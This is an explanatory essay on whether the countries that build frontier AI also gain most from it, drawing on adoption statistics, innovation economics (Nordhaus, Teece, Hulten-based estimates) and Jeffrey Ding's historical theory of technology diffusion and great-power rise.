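# Leading in AI Production and Leading in AI Deployment: Why the Country That Builds a Technology May Not Be the One That Adopts It Best

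## What does it mean to lead in producing AI, and to lead in deploying it?

A country can lead in artificial intelligence by building AI systems or by using them in its firms, schools, hospitals and public offices, whoever built them. Economists and policy researchers increasingly treat these as separate achievements, because the countries that do best at building AI are often not the ones that use it most.

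The United States is the clearest case of a country that leads in producing AI but not in deploying it. It builds most of the world's strongest AI models, yet in the second quarter of 2026 it ranked 21st by the share of working-age people who use generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or computer code on request). Its share was 33.0 percent, according to Microsoft's quarterly estimates, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Ireland and Norway, which build none of the strongest models, were close to 50 percent, as was France. Singapore, which also builds none of them, stood at 64.3 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 73.3, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ in *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026).

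A similar gap exists within the United States. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports usage of 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, while some college towns match the highest rates in the world. Americans everywhere can buy the same models, so where the models were built cannot explain these differences.

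### The terms

A country has a *production lead* when it is ahead in building frontier models and in the chips, data centres, talent and capital behind them. American investors put more than $109 billion of private money into AI in 2024, nearly twelve times the Chinese figure. *AI's Economic Winners* (July 2026), by Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes this comparison but notes that it leaves out heavy spending by the Chinese state. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, was one in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a preview only to a group of organisations working on defence against cyberattacks. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download and run. The Chinese startup DeepSeek released one,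 DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and a bank in a country with no AI laboratory can run it on its own machines.

A *deployment lead* means being ahead in how widely and deeply a society uses AI, regardless of who built it. Singapore has such a lead by Microsoft's figures. *Adoption* is the decision of a person, firm or agency to start using a technology, as when a dental practice begins to draft its letters with a chatbot. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of the world's working-age people using AI rose from 16.3 to 17.8 percent in one quarter, and it reached 18.8 percent in the next. A *diffusion lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its wide use, or between wide use and measurable productivity gains. Three and a half years after ChatGPT came out in late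 2022, more than four in five working-age people worldwide were still not using AI, so the first of these lags has not yet ended for most of the world.

Economists also distinguish the *extensive margin* of use, which is how many people or firms use a technology at all, from the *intensive margin*, which is how much each of them uses it. In the European Central Bank's survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, which Patterson cites, 33 percent of firms used AI infrequently, 31 percent moderately and 7 percent significantly. About seven firms in ten therefore used AI, but few used it heavily.

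A *general-purpose technology* is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity, for example, lit streets, drove factory machines and made the refrigerator and the radio possible. Whether AI is a general-purpose technology matters because the benefits of such a technology come from thousands of uses, including in places far from where it was invented, while a tool useful in only one industry can enrich the country that hosts that industry.

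*Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of what technology adds. A bakery that turns out more loaves with the same bakers and the same ovens has raised it. For a whole economy, economists estimate its growth as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

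Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, the capital stock by 3 percent and hours worked by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of national income. Extra capital then accounts for 1 point of the growth and extra labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. This includes the effects of better technology, but also of better management, luck and measurement error, which is one reason economists find it hard to attribute a gain to AI.

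### From invention to national income

Several steps lie between a laboratory's result and a richer country. Researchers invent a method and train a model. Companies turn the model into a product, such as a chatbot or a feature in office software. People, firms and agencies adopt the product, then reorganise their work around it. This takes *complementary investment*, the spending on skills, reorganisation, software and data needed to make a technology productive. If the reorganisation succeeds, productivity rises, meaning that the same labour and capital produce more. The extra output adds to national income, less whatever the country pays foreigners for the models, chips and computing it uses.

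A country can rank differently at each step of producing and deploying AI. China receives nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patent grants, by Patterson's account, but a shortage of leading-edge chips has slowed Chinese companies in training frontier models at scale. The United States leads in both models and products. American services drew 93 percent of visits to large language model websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that Patterson cites. But the country ranks 21st in adoption. In the euro area, many firms have adopted AI but not expanded their use of it. They most often named a lack of AI skills as the barrier to wider use, followed by trouble fitting AI into their existing systems. Both are problems of complementary investment, which a better model from abroad would only partly solve.

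The later steps are the hardest to observe. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had begun to grow faster four or five years earlier, too soon for generative AI to be the cause, and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show. Forecasts of those effects differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He based this on *exposure*, the share of an economy's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, and on the gains that earlier researchers had measured on single tasks. Anthropic, extrapolating from how people use its models, estimated in late 2025 that existing systems could add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, or nearly 20 percent over a decade. Labour productivity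 also rises when workers get more equipment, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but that cannot explain a gap this large. Acemoglu's inputs describe much weaker systems than those of 2026, Anthropic sells the product it is assessing, and neither estimate shows which country will get the gains.

A country can also earn a good income from a single step in AI production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips, and Japanese companies make roughly 90 percent of certain chipmaking materials. Patterson treats such countries as holding chokepoints that give them influence on AI out of proportion to the models they build.

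### Patterson's argument

Patterson's central claim is that deployment is "fairly independent of development", so the United States and China, which lead in building frontier models, will not necessarily gain the most from AI. She supports this by comparing what development and deployment each require.

Developing AI takes researchers and engineers who can build frontier models, education systems that train them, and capital on a scale that few countries can raise. It also takes infrastructure: advanced chips and the minerals that go into them, computing systems, data, and data centres with enough land, water and electricity. The government and the public must be willing to accept these demands. Patterson points to American states that have pushed back on new data centres over living costs, jobs and the environment.

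Her list for deployment is more modest. A country needs enough internet connectivity, available electricity, good data, interested households, competitive businesses and a supportive government. Electricity and a supportive government are on both lists, but the deployment list does not include the elite researchers, enormous capital and top chips that keep most countries out of frontier development. A country weak in research can therefore still deploy quickly and, she argues, grow through higher productivity. Her examples are the UAE and Singapore, which both invested heavily in high-speed internet and in digital training for students and workers.

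The comparison is persuasive, but two small, rich states are weak evidence for a general rule. Patterson notes that richer countries use more AI. She also quotes the World Bank's finding that high-income countries, with 17 percent of the world's population, account for 87 percent of notable AI models. Across the whole world, countries that make more AI also tend to use more of it, probably because wealth helps with both. The independence she describes between making AI and using it is easiest to see among rich countries, where good internet connections and schooling are common but frontier laboratories are rare.

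Patterson's own account contains another limit. She expects AI to bring growth partly by helping workers and partly by cutting costs, with labour markets deciding much of the balance, but also through new inventions that companies can sell. She finds that most known innovation of this last kind has so far come from countries that already have leading models and scientists, as with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. The qualifier "fairly" is therefore important. A country can probably use AI widely without building it, and still find that the most valuable new products come from the places that do both.

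In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, an August 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, Patterson also called it premature to assume that the United States will stay ahead in AI development. Her co-host Sebastian Mallaby cited an estimate that 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact*, Lee Jong-Wha (2026), a former chief economist of the Asian Development Bank, points out that electricity, the combustion engine and the internet took decades to yield large productivity gains because firms first had to reorganise production, build infrastructure and develop skills. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of the rise and fall of great powers on the same idea.

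Others think that leadership in AI depends on having the most advanced models. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its model, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, told the chamber that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares this to the alarm of 1957, when Americans took a Soviet satellite the size of a beach ball as proof that their country was falling behind. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a weightier argument that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why deployment, manufacturing and energy should count for so much less than the models.

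To some extent the two camps are arguing about different questions. Lee and Patterson mainly ask who will be richer, while Amodei worries about who will be able to coerce whom. A lead of a few months in models could matter a great deal in a military crisis but hardly affect hospital productivity. The two views conflict directly only if a lead in frontier models grows so large, or compounds so quickly, that it also determines who will be richer.

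### Four groups of countries

Countries fall into four rough groups, depending on whether they are strong or weak in producing AI and in deploying it. "Strong" means strong relative to other countries, and the lines between groups are not sharp.

China may be strong in both developing and deploying AI. Patterson counts it among the leaders in each, and its government has an unusually concrete reason to promote adoption, because it wants to double income per head between 2020 and 2035. That requires growth of nearly 4.2 percent a year from 2026 onward while the workforce shrinks.

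The United States, on Microsoft's ranking, is strong in production only. Its usage rate of 33.0 percent is below those of the leading countries, but well above the world's 18.8 percent and also above the 28.8 percent average of the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North. Singapore is strong in deployment only. It is a clearer example than the UAE, which is also building very large data centres and so has a growing stake in production. Thailand, which builds no frontier models and had a usage rate of 13.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, is for now strong in neither.

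These rankings all depend on the measure. Patterson puts the United States among the world's leaders in deployment, and by number of users she is right, since a third of its working-age population is roughly seventy million people, several times the users of the UAE and Singapore combined. South Korea's rank changes even more with the measure. It came 12th in the second quarter of 2026, with 40.6 percent of working-age people using generative AI, as Nam (2026) reported in *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* from Microsoft's figures. A few months later the Bank of Korea asked 16,342 employed people whether they used generative AI for work, and 66.5 percent said yes, compared with 43 percent in the United States. 송 (2026), in *한국, AI 업무활용률 ‘최고’… 66.5%로 美 43% 등 앞서*, reported that South Korea ranked highest among the major countries. Microsoft estimates use among everyone of working age,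 while the Bank of Korea measures use at work among people with jobs.

Readiness for AI is also distinct from its use. Lee cites an index of governments' preparedness for AI that ranks the United States first, about twenty places above its rank in actual use. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) keeps separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion rather than combining a country's strengths into one score. However, its diffusion figures cannot establish China's rank, because they start from activity on Microsoft's own platforms. According to a note to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

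## Who gains more from a new technology, its makers or its users?

The makers of a new technology gain through profits and wages, and its users gain through lower costs and better products. The price determines how they split the total gain. Suppose an insurance company spends $100 of staff time on each claim, and an AI service cuts that to $40. The service costs its maker $8 per claim to supply, so the two companies together gain $52. If the maker charges $10, it keeps $2 and the insurer keeps $50. A maker without competitors could charge almost $60 and keep nearly all of the gain. If several makers sell equally good services, the fee drops towards $8, and competition among insurers then turns much of the saving into cheaper policies.

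If the maker is in one country and the insurer in another, the price also determines which country gains more. A producing country therefore gains most when its companies can keep prices well above costs for a long time. Long before generative AI existed, economists were studying how often innovators manage to do this.

### How much innovators keep

The best-known estimate comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He calculated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created for society, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004).

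Nordhaus measured Schumpeterian profits, the profits a company earns beyond a normal return on its investment and risk. He named them after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw temporary monopoly as the reward for innovation. When a better method cuts costs, the more of the gain innovators keep, the more their profits rise and the less prices fall. Using data on American business outside farming since the Second World War, Nordhaus estimated that innovators collect about 7 percent of an innovation's social value in its first year. He estimated that this income then shrinks by about 20 percent a year, as patents expire, competitors copy the idea or find a way round it, and better products arrive.

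Suppose an innovation is worth $100 million to society every year. The innovator collects $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the eleventh. With future amounts discounted at about 9 percent a year, the innovator receives roughly 2.2 percent of the total value.

Nordhaus then applied the estimate to the technology stocks of the late 1990s. The market value of computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. He showed that a rise of that size would make sense if productivity growth in the sector had jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year and innovators could keep 90 percent of the gain. If they kept their historical share, the same jump would justify a rise of only about $400 billion. Investors were probably right that the technology was valuable but overestimated how much of that value its makers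 would keep.

The 2.2 percent is an average, and the share varies widely. Drug companies with strong patents keep far more, while advances in weather forecasting are public knowledge and earn their discoverers almost nothing. The estimate also covers only profits above the normal return. A producing country also gets salaries, ordinary returns on capital and tax revenue, so its share of the gain is larger than its innovators' share. Nordhaus did not compare countries, and most users of American innovations in his data were Americans, so most of the other 98 percent stayed in the United States. When a country exports its technology, more of that gain goes to users abroad.

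### How inventors lose the profit

In a 1986 paper, the business economist David Teece explained why inventors can gain so little from their inventions. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, attributes much of this to how easily others can copy an invention. The formula for Coca-Cola is easy to protect because the company can sell the drink while keeping the recipe secret. The simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under constraints, is almost impossible to protect because anyone who reads it can use it. Patents help less than people expect, since competitors can often design around them at modest cost.

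Timing also affects who profits from an invention. In a young industry, companies sell very different designs until one becomes the standard, and an inventor who has committed to the wrong one may never recover. The British company De Havilland put its Comet jet into airline service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but the Comet had technical and commercial flaws, and Boeing's design became the standard. Once a standard exists, companies compete on price, and success depends on what Teece calls complementary assets, meaning the factories, sales networks and repair services needed to bring an invention to market. (Sellers need these assets, whereas users make the complementary investments.) If the invention is easy to copy and these assets are specialised and scarce, their owners can take most of the profit.

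Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, invented it, and EMI began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training, support and servicing to run the complicated machine, and EMI could not provide them well. General Electric and Technicare could, and they already had good reputations with hospitals. They took the scanner apart, copied its essential features and improved on it. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In October 1979 Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and that same year losses on scanners drove EMI into a takeover by another British company. General Electric later acquired the scanner business.

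Britain had the invention and the prize, but an American company got most of the business. Teece thought this could happen to whole nations, and suggested that the ability to innovate may be the last advantage a declining economy loses. He also noted that a government can deliberately shift the profit by closing its market so that a foreign inventor has to license the technology to local firms.

AI fits this account only in part. The strongest models resemble Coca-Cola's recipe, because their makers sell access and keep the parameters secret. But competitors have repeatedly matched each other's models within months, and some give theirs away. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reports that the American company Airbnb relies on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for its customer service. Anyone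 can download the model's weights, so Alibaba has little power to charge for it, and most of the benefit goes to Airbnb and its customers. The complementary assets in AI are also spread over every industry that uses it. EMI might have found one partner to service scanners, but no AI company can own the hospitals, banks and factories where people use its models.

### Estimating what users gain

Economists estimate the users' side with a multiplication:

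productivity gain ≈ share of tasks that AI can affect × share of those tasks where AI is in use × cost saving on each task

The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. When one part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of GDP and its costs fall by 10 percent, national productivity rises by 0.2 percent.

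Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this method to reach his estimate of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He took from earlier research that tasks worth 19.9 percent of the economy were exposed to AI. A study of computer vision, software that interprets images, gave him the proportion of exposed tasks that companies would find it worthwhile to automate within ten years, which was 23 percent. For the saving, he averaged experiments on customer service and professional writing and got 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so this is about 14.4 percent of their total cost. The product is:

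0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

That is less than 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu also thought the true ten-year figure could be below 0.53 percent, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while much other work depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

AI's progress since then has raised all of his inputs. The exposure figure described the language models of 2023, which could draft and summarise but could not complete long tasks alone. Systems in 2026 can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. The 27 percent comes from experiments with assistants that helped people work faster, and an agent that does the whole task can save much more. The share in use is harder to judge. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports an estimate by the economist Alex Bick and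 colleagues that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day, and a worker who uses AI for one task may do twenty others without it.

Because the formula multiplies its three inputs, doubling all of them would raise the total eightfold, to about 5.3 percent over ten years. That is still far below Anthropic's estimate of nearly 20 percent for labour productivity, though the two measures differ. The formula also leaves out the delay between adoption and its benefits, as well as gains from new products and faster scientific discovery, which could be the largest.

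### Why the gains differ by country

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, extended the method to the G7 group of large advanced economies in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. They assumed an average gain of 30 percent on tasks done with AI. They counted a firm as an adopter only if it used AI in its core business, so occasionally drafting an email with a chatbot did not count. They then projected adoption to 2034 in three scenarios. The slow scenario followed the path of electricity, the medium one that of computers and the internet, and the fast one that of mobile phones. The medium and fast scenarios also assumed that extra software would make AI useful for more tasks.

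| Country | Share of the economy in the five most exposed sectors | Firms using AI in core work by 2034 | Added labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 30% to about 60% | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| United Kingdom | about 23% | 30% to about 60% | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Italy and Japan | about 15% | 15% to 50% | 0.2 to 0.8 points |

Even the smaller gains would matter, because G7 labour productivity grew by an average of only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to the OECD figures in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). The fast scenario would more than double that rate in every G7 country.

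The differences come partly from each country's mix of industries. The five sectors most exposed to AI are computer services, telecommunications, publishing and media, finance, and professional services such as law and accounting. AI can affect between 50 and 80 percent of tasks in such knowledge-intensive work, compared with 10 to 30 percent in farming, mining and construction. Filippucci and colleagues expect German firms to adopt AI about as widely as American ones, but only about 15 percent of the German economy is in the most exposed sectors, so Germany should gain less from the same level of adoption.

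These projections do not include the number of frontier models a country builds as an input. The United States does well in them because it has many lawyers, bankers and programmers and because its firms adopt AI relatively quickly. However, Filippucci and colleagues say the gains depend on access to the world's most advanced models, which a country that has to import them could lose.

Filippucci and colleagues' figures are weakest on adoption. Official survey questions differ between countries, and for Britain and Japan the researchers had to predict current use from skills, digital infrastructure and the mix of industries. They rank American firms near the top of the G7 for AI adoption, while Microsoft ranks the United States 21st in the world for use by individuals. Both can be true, because the first ranking counts firms that rely on AI in their main business and the second counts people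 who use it at all.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two economies are the same size, and the tasks that AI can affect make up 20 percent of GDP in each. AI cuts the cost of a task by 15 percent. One country builds AI and uses it in 30 percent of these tasks, so it gains 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.9 percent of GDP. It earns another 0.5 percent of GDP by selling AI abroad. The other country builds none but uses AI in 60 percent of the tasks. It gains 1.8 percent of GDP and pays 0.3 percent to foreign suppliers. The importer finishes slightly ahead, with a net gain of 1.5 percent against the builder's 1.4 percent.

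Small changes reverse the result:

| Illustrative case | Producer's gain (% of GDP) | Importer's gain (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Producer uses AI in 40% of the tasks instead of 30% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| The price of traded AI doubles | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| The cost saving doubles to 30%, with prices unchanged | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The importer comes out ahead when its extra gain from wider use is larger than the producer's exports and its own payments abroad combined. In the original case, those amounts are 0.9 and 0.8 percent of GDP. More capable AI therefore helps the importer most if competition keeps prices down, and the producer most if its companies can raise prices as the product improves. This is why Nordhaus's small share matters so much to the argument.

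The example favours the producer by counting all export earnings as a gain, although the engineers and electricity behind those exports could have produced something else. Two other simplifications favour the importer. The example leaves out the cost of retraining staff and reorganising work, which is higher for the country that uses AI more. It also assumes that AI saves as much on the last tasks a country hands over as on the first, although firms probably begin with the most suitable ones. A gap in use of this size is at least plausible. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI in Singapore is nearly twice the American share, though nobody has measured the share of tasks in the same way.

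### What producers earned in 2026

Producers earned so much in 2026 that the importer's advantage looked far from safe. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, reported $115.8 billion in revenue and $65.3 billion in net income in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its yearly profit would equal roughly 0.8 percent of American GDP, more than the export income in the example. But much of that money comes from American companies building data centres, so part of it only transfers income within the United States.

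Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter from $1.4 billion a year earlier, yet it made an operating loss of $567 million, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Teece's account fits the contrast between Anthropic and Nvidia well. Several companies make strong models, but all of them need chips that few companies can supply, so Nvidia has collected more of the profit than a leading model maker has. Nordhaus's average would suggest that Nvidia's profits will shrink by a fifth a year, but whether they do depends on how soon competitors can match its chips.

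Building data centres has also raised American investment. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). These figures come from the government's first estimate, which put GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. The Bureau of Economic Analysis later revised GDP growth to 4.3 percent, compared with 2.2 percent in the second quarter (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

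Much less of that growth came from AI equipment than the investment figures suggest, because the United States imports much of that equipment. When an American company buys a $1 million server from abroad, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers, their parts and semiconductors took away, according to economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports that analysts at Euler, a Russian firm, put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points of annual growth.

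Subtracting imports only removes spending on equipment made in other countries, which count that production in their own GDP. It does not mean that imported servers made the American economy smaller. The quarter may also have been unusual, since buyers were hurrying to import goods before a 15 percent duty on polysilicon products took effect in December. Chinn's comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States. CSIS reports that growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1 percent without information-processing equipment and software, but this figure exaggerates how much the economy depended on AI because it removes the investment while still subtracting the matching imports.

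The AI boom also creates problems for the rest of the American economy. The economist Dean Baker notes that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that builders in several regions cannot find workers. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) adds that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter. Offices that want new computers to use AI have to compete for them with the companies building it.

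The producing country also gains from rising share prices. On 2 January 2026 Tesla, the least valuable of the seven largest American technology companies, was worth $1.46 trillion by CSIS's figures, more than the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi combined. Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that technology shares have made many American households much richer since ChatGPT came out, and Baker thinks these gains are driving much of the growth in consumer spending. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, and by Nordhaus's figures, investors in the late 1990s expected about fifteen times too much.

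A company's shareholders can also live in other countries. Nvidia is among the largest holdings of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil income.

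## In past industrial revolutions, did the inventing country come out ahead?

When EMI lost the scanner market, Britain lost one business. Political scientists have asked whether the same thing can happen in an industrial revolution, when a new technology changes most of an economy, or whether the country that makes the breakthroughs ends up richer and more powerful than its rivals.

Inventing countries have sometimes come out ahead, but not always. Britain built the first practical steam engines and became the leading economy of the nineteenth century. Germany dominated the chemical industry before the First World War, Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union spent heavily on research, yet none of them became the world's leading economy. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who wrote the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, thinks the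 difference lies in how widely each country used the new technology. In *Research*, Ding says he set out to learn why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than which state introduced them.

### Two theories of how technology makes countries powerful

Ding was arguing against leading-sector theory. Historians such as Paul Kennedy popularised it, according to a book review from the IMF (2024). In this theory, a breakthrough creates a new, fast-growing industry. The country whose firms master the industry first has few competitors, so it earns high profits and exports to everyone else. Those earnings make it richer than its rivals, and it stays ahead until they catch up or a newer industry appears elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory,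 that great powers rose through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will pay for frontier research, train the best experts it can find and try to keep its discoveries from leaking abroad.

In Ding's theory, a general-purpose technology usually arrives in a crude form that suits only a few users. The first steam engines pumped water out of mines, and engineers had to redesign them before they could power mill machinery. Every sector needs this kind of adaptation, so a country needs many competent engineers and mechanics more than it needs a few brilliant inventors. Ding uses the term *skill infrastructure* for the education and training systems that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. With a wide pool, the technology spreads from sector to sector over several decades and raises productivity almost everywhere.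 The country where this happens fastest outgrows its rivals, even if one of them invented the technology.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | Dominating innovation in a few new industries | Spreading a general-purpose technology through most sectors |
| When the advantage appears | Early, while rivals are still behind | Late, often after decades |
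| Where productivity rises | Mostly in the new industries | Across the economy |
| People who matter most | Top scientists and inventors | A broad base of engineers and technicians |

Breadth matters because, under Hulten's theorem, a sector's contribution to national productivity growth depends on its size as well as its own productivity growth. Suppose a new industry makes up 4 percent of an economy and its productivity grows by 10 percent a year. It adds 0.4 points to national productivity growth. A general-purpose technology that adds only 1 percent a year, but across sectors covering 70 percent of the economy, contributes 0.7 points. Electricity had this advantage because nearly every sector could use it, as Ding points out in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. But if the new industry grows to 10 percent of the economy, it adds a full point, more than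 the general-purpose technology, and export profits are additional.

Ding asks how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said that his book does not completely explain why Britain became a great power.

### Britain and its machines

In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery spread through its whole economy, though this took longer than the rise of cotton. He thinks cotton, the obvious leading sector of the First Industrial Revolution, gets too much attention. Mechanical spinning turned cotton from a minor trade into an industry that supplied about half of Britain's exports by the 1830s.

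Britain needed people to build, install and repair those machines. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working men, and trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. In *Jeffrey Ding. Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review of Ding's book, Xudong Gao (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that Ding should have said more about artisan networks and informal apprenticeships, which made up for Britain's weak higher education. The criticism fits Ding's general idea, because apprenticeships also widen the pool of skilled people, but it makes the formal institutions he emphasises look less important.

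Britain's experience doesn't clearly favor either theory, because Britain both dominated cotton and spread machinery widely. The best way to test the theories is to see where productivity grew, but economic historians disagree about that. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that most of the gains came from a handful of industries such as cotton and iron, while Peter Temin found signs of progress across much of British manufacturing. Ding's account holds only if something close to Temin's view is right.

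### German chemistry and American machine tools

The decades before 1914 are a better test, because the strongest country in a new industry was not the one that spread new methods most widely. By 1913, German firms made more than four fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and Germany had outstanding scientists and technical schools. In a discussion of Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that supporters of leading-sector theory treat Germany's rise as a model case (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025, in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*).

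The United States had fewer famous chemists, but it was better at using ordinary chemical processes in many industries. Ding gives even more weight to machine tools, the lathes, milling machines and grinders that cut metal to an exact shape. Accurate machine tools let a factory make thousands of identical parts that workers can assemble without filing each one to fit. American gunmakers used this method first. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars then needed to cut metal in much the same way, so an improvement developed for one industry soon helped the others. Congress had also begun to increase the supply of engineers through the Morrill Act of 1862, which gave states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and engineering.

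Few of the underlying inventions were American. The British engineer Henry Maudslay built some of the most important early machine tools, and the French gunsmith Honoré Blanc was making muskets with interchangeable parts in the 1780s. The United States is the clearest example in Ding's book of a country that gained the most from technology others pioneered.

The figures support Ding, with some qualifications. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American output per head rose from about 77 percent of the British level in 1870 to 108 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from a little under 60 percent to 74 percent. Only the United States overtook Britain on this measure. But Germany, which was strong in chemicals, roughly doubled its output per head in those years, growing almost as fast as the United States, and its total output passed Britain's.

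The United States also had plentiful land, coal and iron ore, a growing population and an enormous home market without internal tariffs. Expensive machines that make identical parts are profitable only if a firm can sell a great many of those parts, so machine tools may have spread faster in America partly because of the size of its market rather than the number of its engineers.

The two categories are also hard to separate. Drezner, of Tufts University, lists steam engines and electricity among the leading sectors of their periods, while economists usually class both as general-purpose technologies. Gao finds that the categories overlap in Ding's own tables. If a technology can go in either category, scholars can more easily read a country's success as support for the theory they prefer.

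### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s and were very strong in semiconductors. Leading-sector theory implied that Japan should have taken economic leadership from the United States, but it never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading faster and more widely through the American economy. In Japan, computers did not change services enough to raise productivity on a large scale. American universities had created computer science degrees that trained many programmers, and American productivity grew strongly in the 1990s. Wei and Solingen consider Japan strong support for Ding because it had what leading-sector theory said was needed and still did not overtake the United States.

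David Kang, a specialist on East Asia at the University of Southern California, thinks there is a simpler reason. Japan had about 130 million people in the 1990s, too few to match the total output of the United States. Kang puts the American population at 350 million and concludes that Japan would have needed nearly three times America's output per head. The American population was about 250 million in 1990, but Japan would still have needed roughly twice America's output per head, which was never likely.

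Ding replies that he is comparing productivity among countries whose economies are both large and efficient, and that Japan was a serious challenger by this measure. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP per head reached about 85 percent of America's, and its total GDP reached 71 percent. These figures cannot use the same method, because Japan had about half as many people, so 85 percent of America's output per head would give it only a little over 40 percent of the total output. The 71 percent probably converts Japanese output at market exchange rates, which were unusually favourable to Japan when the yen peaked in 1995. Japan had come close to American living standards, but its economy was much smaller relative to America's than Ding's reply suggests.

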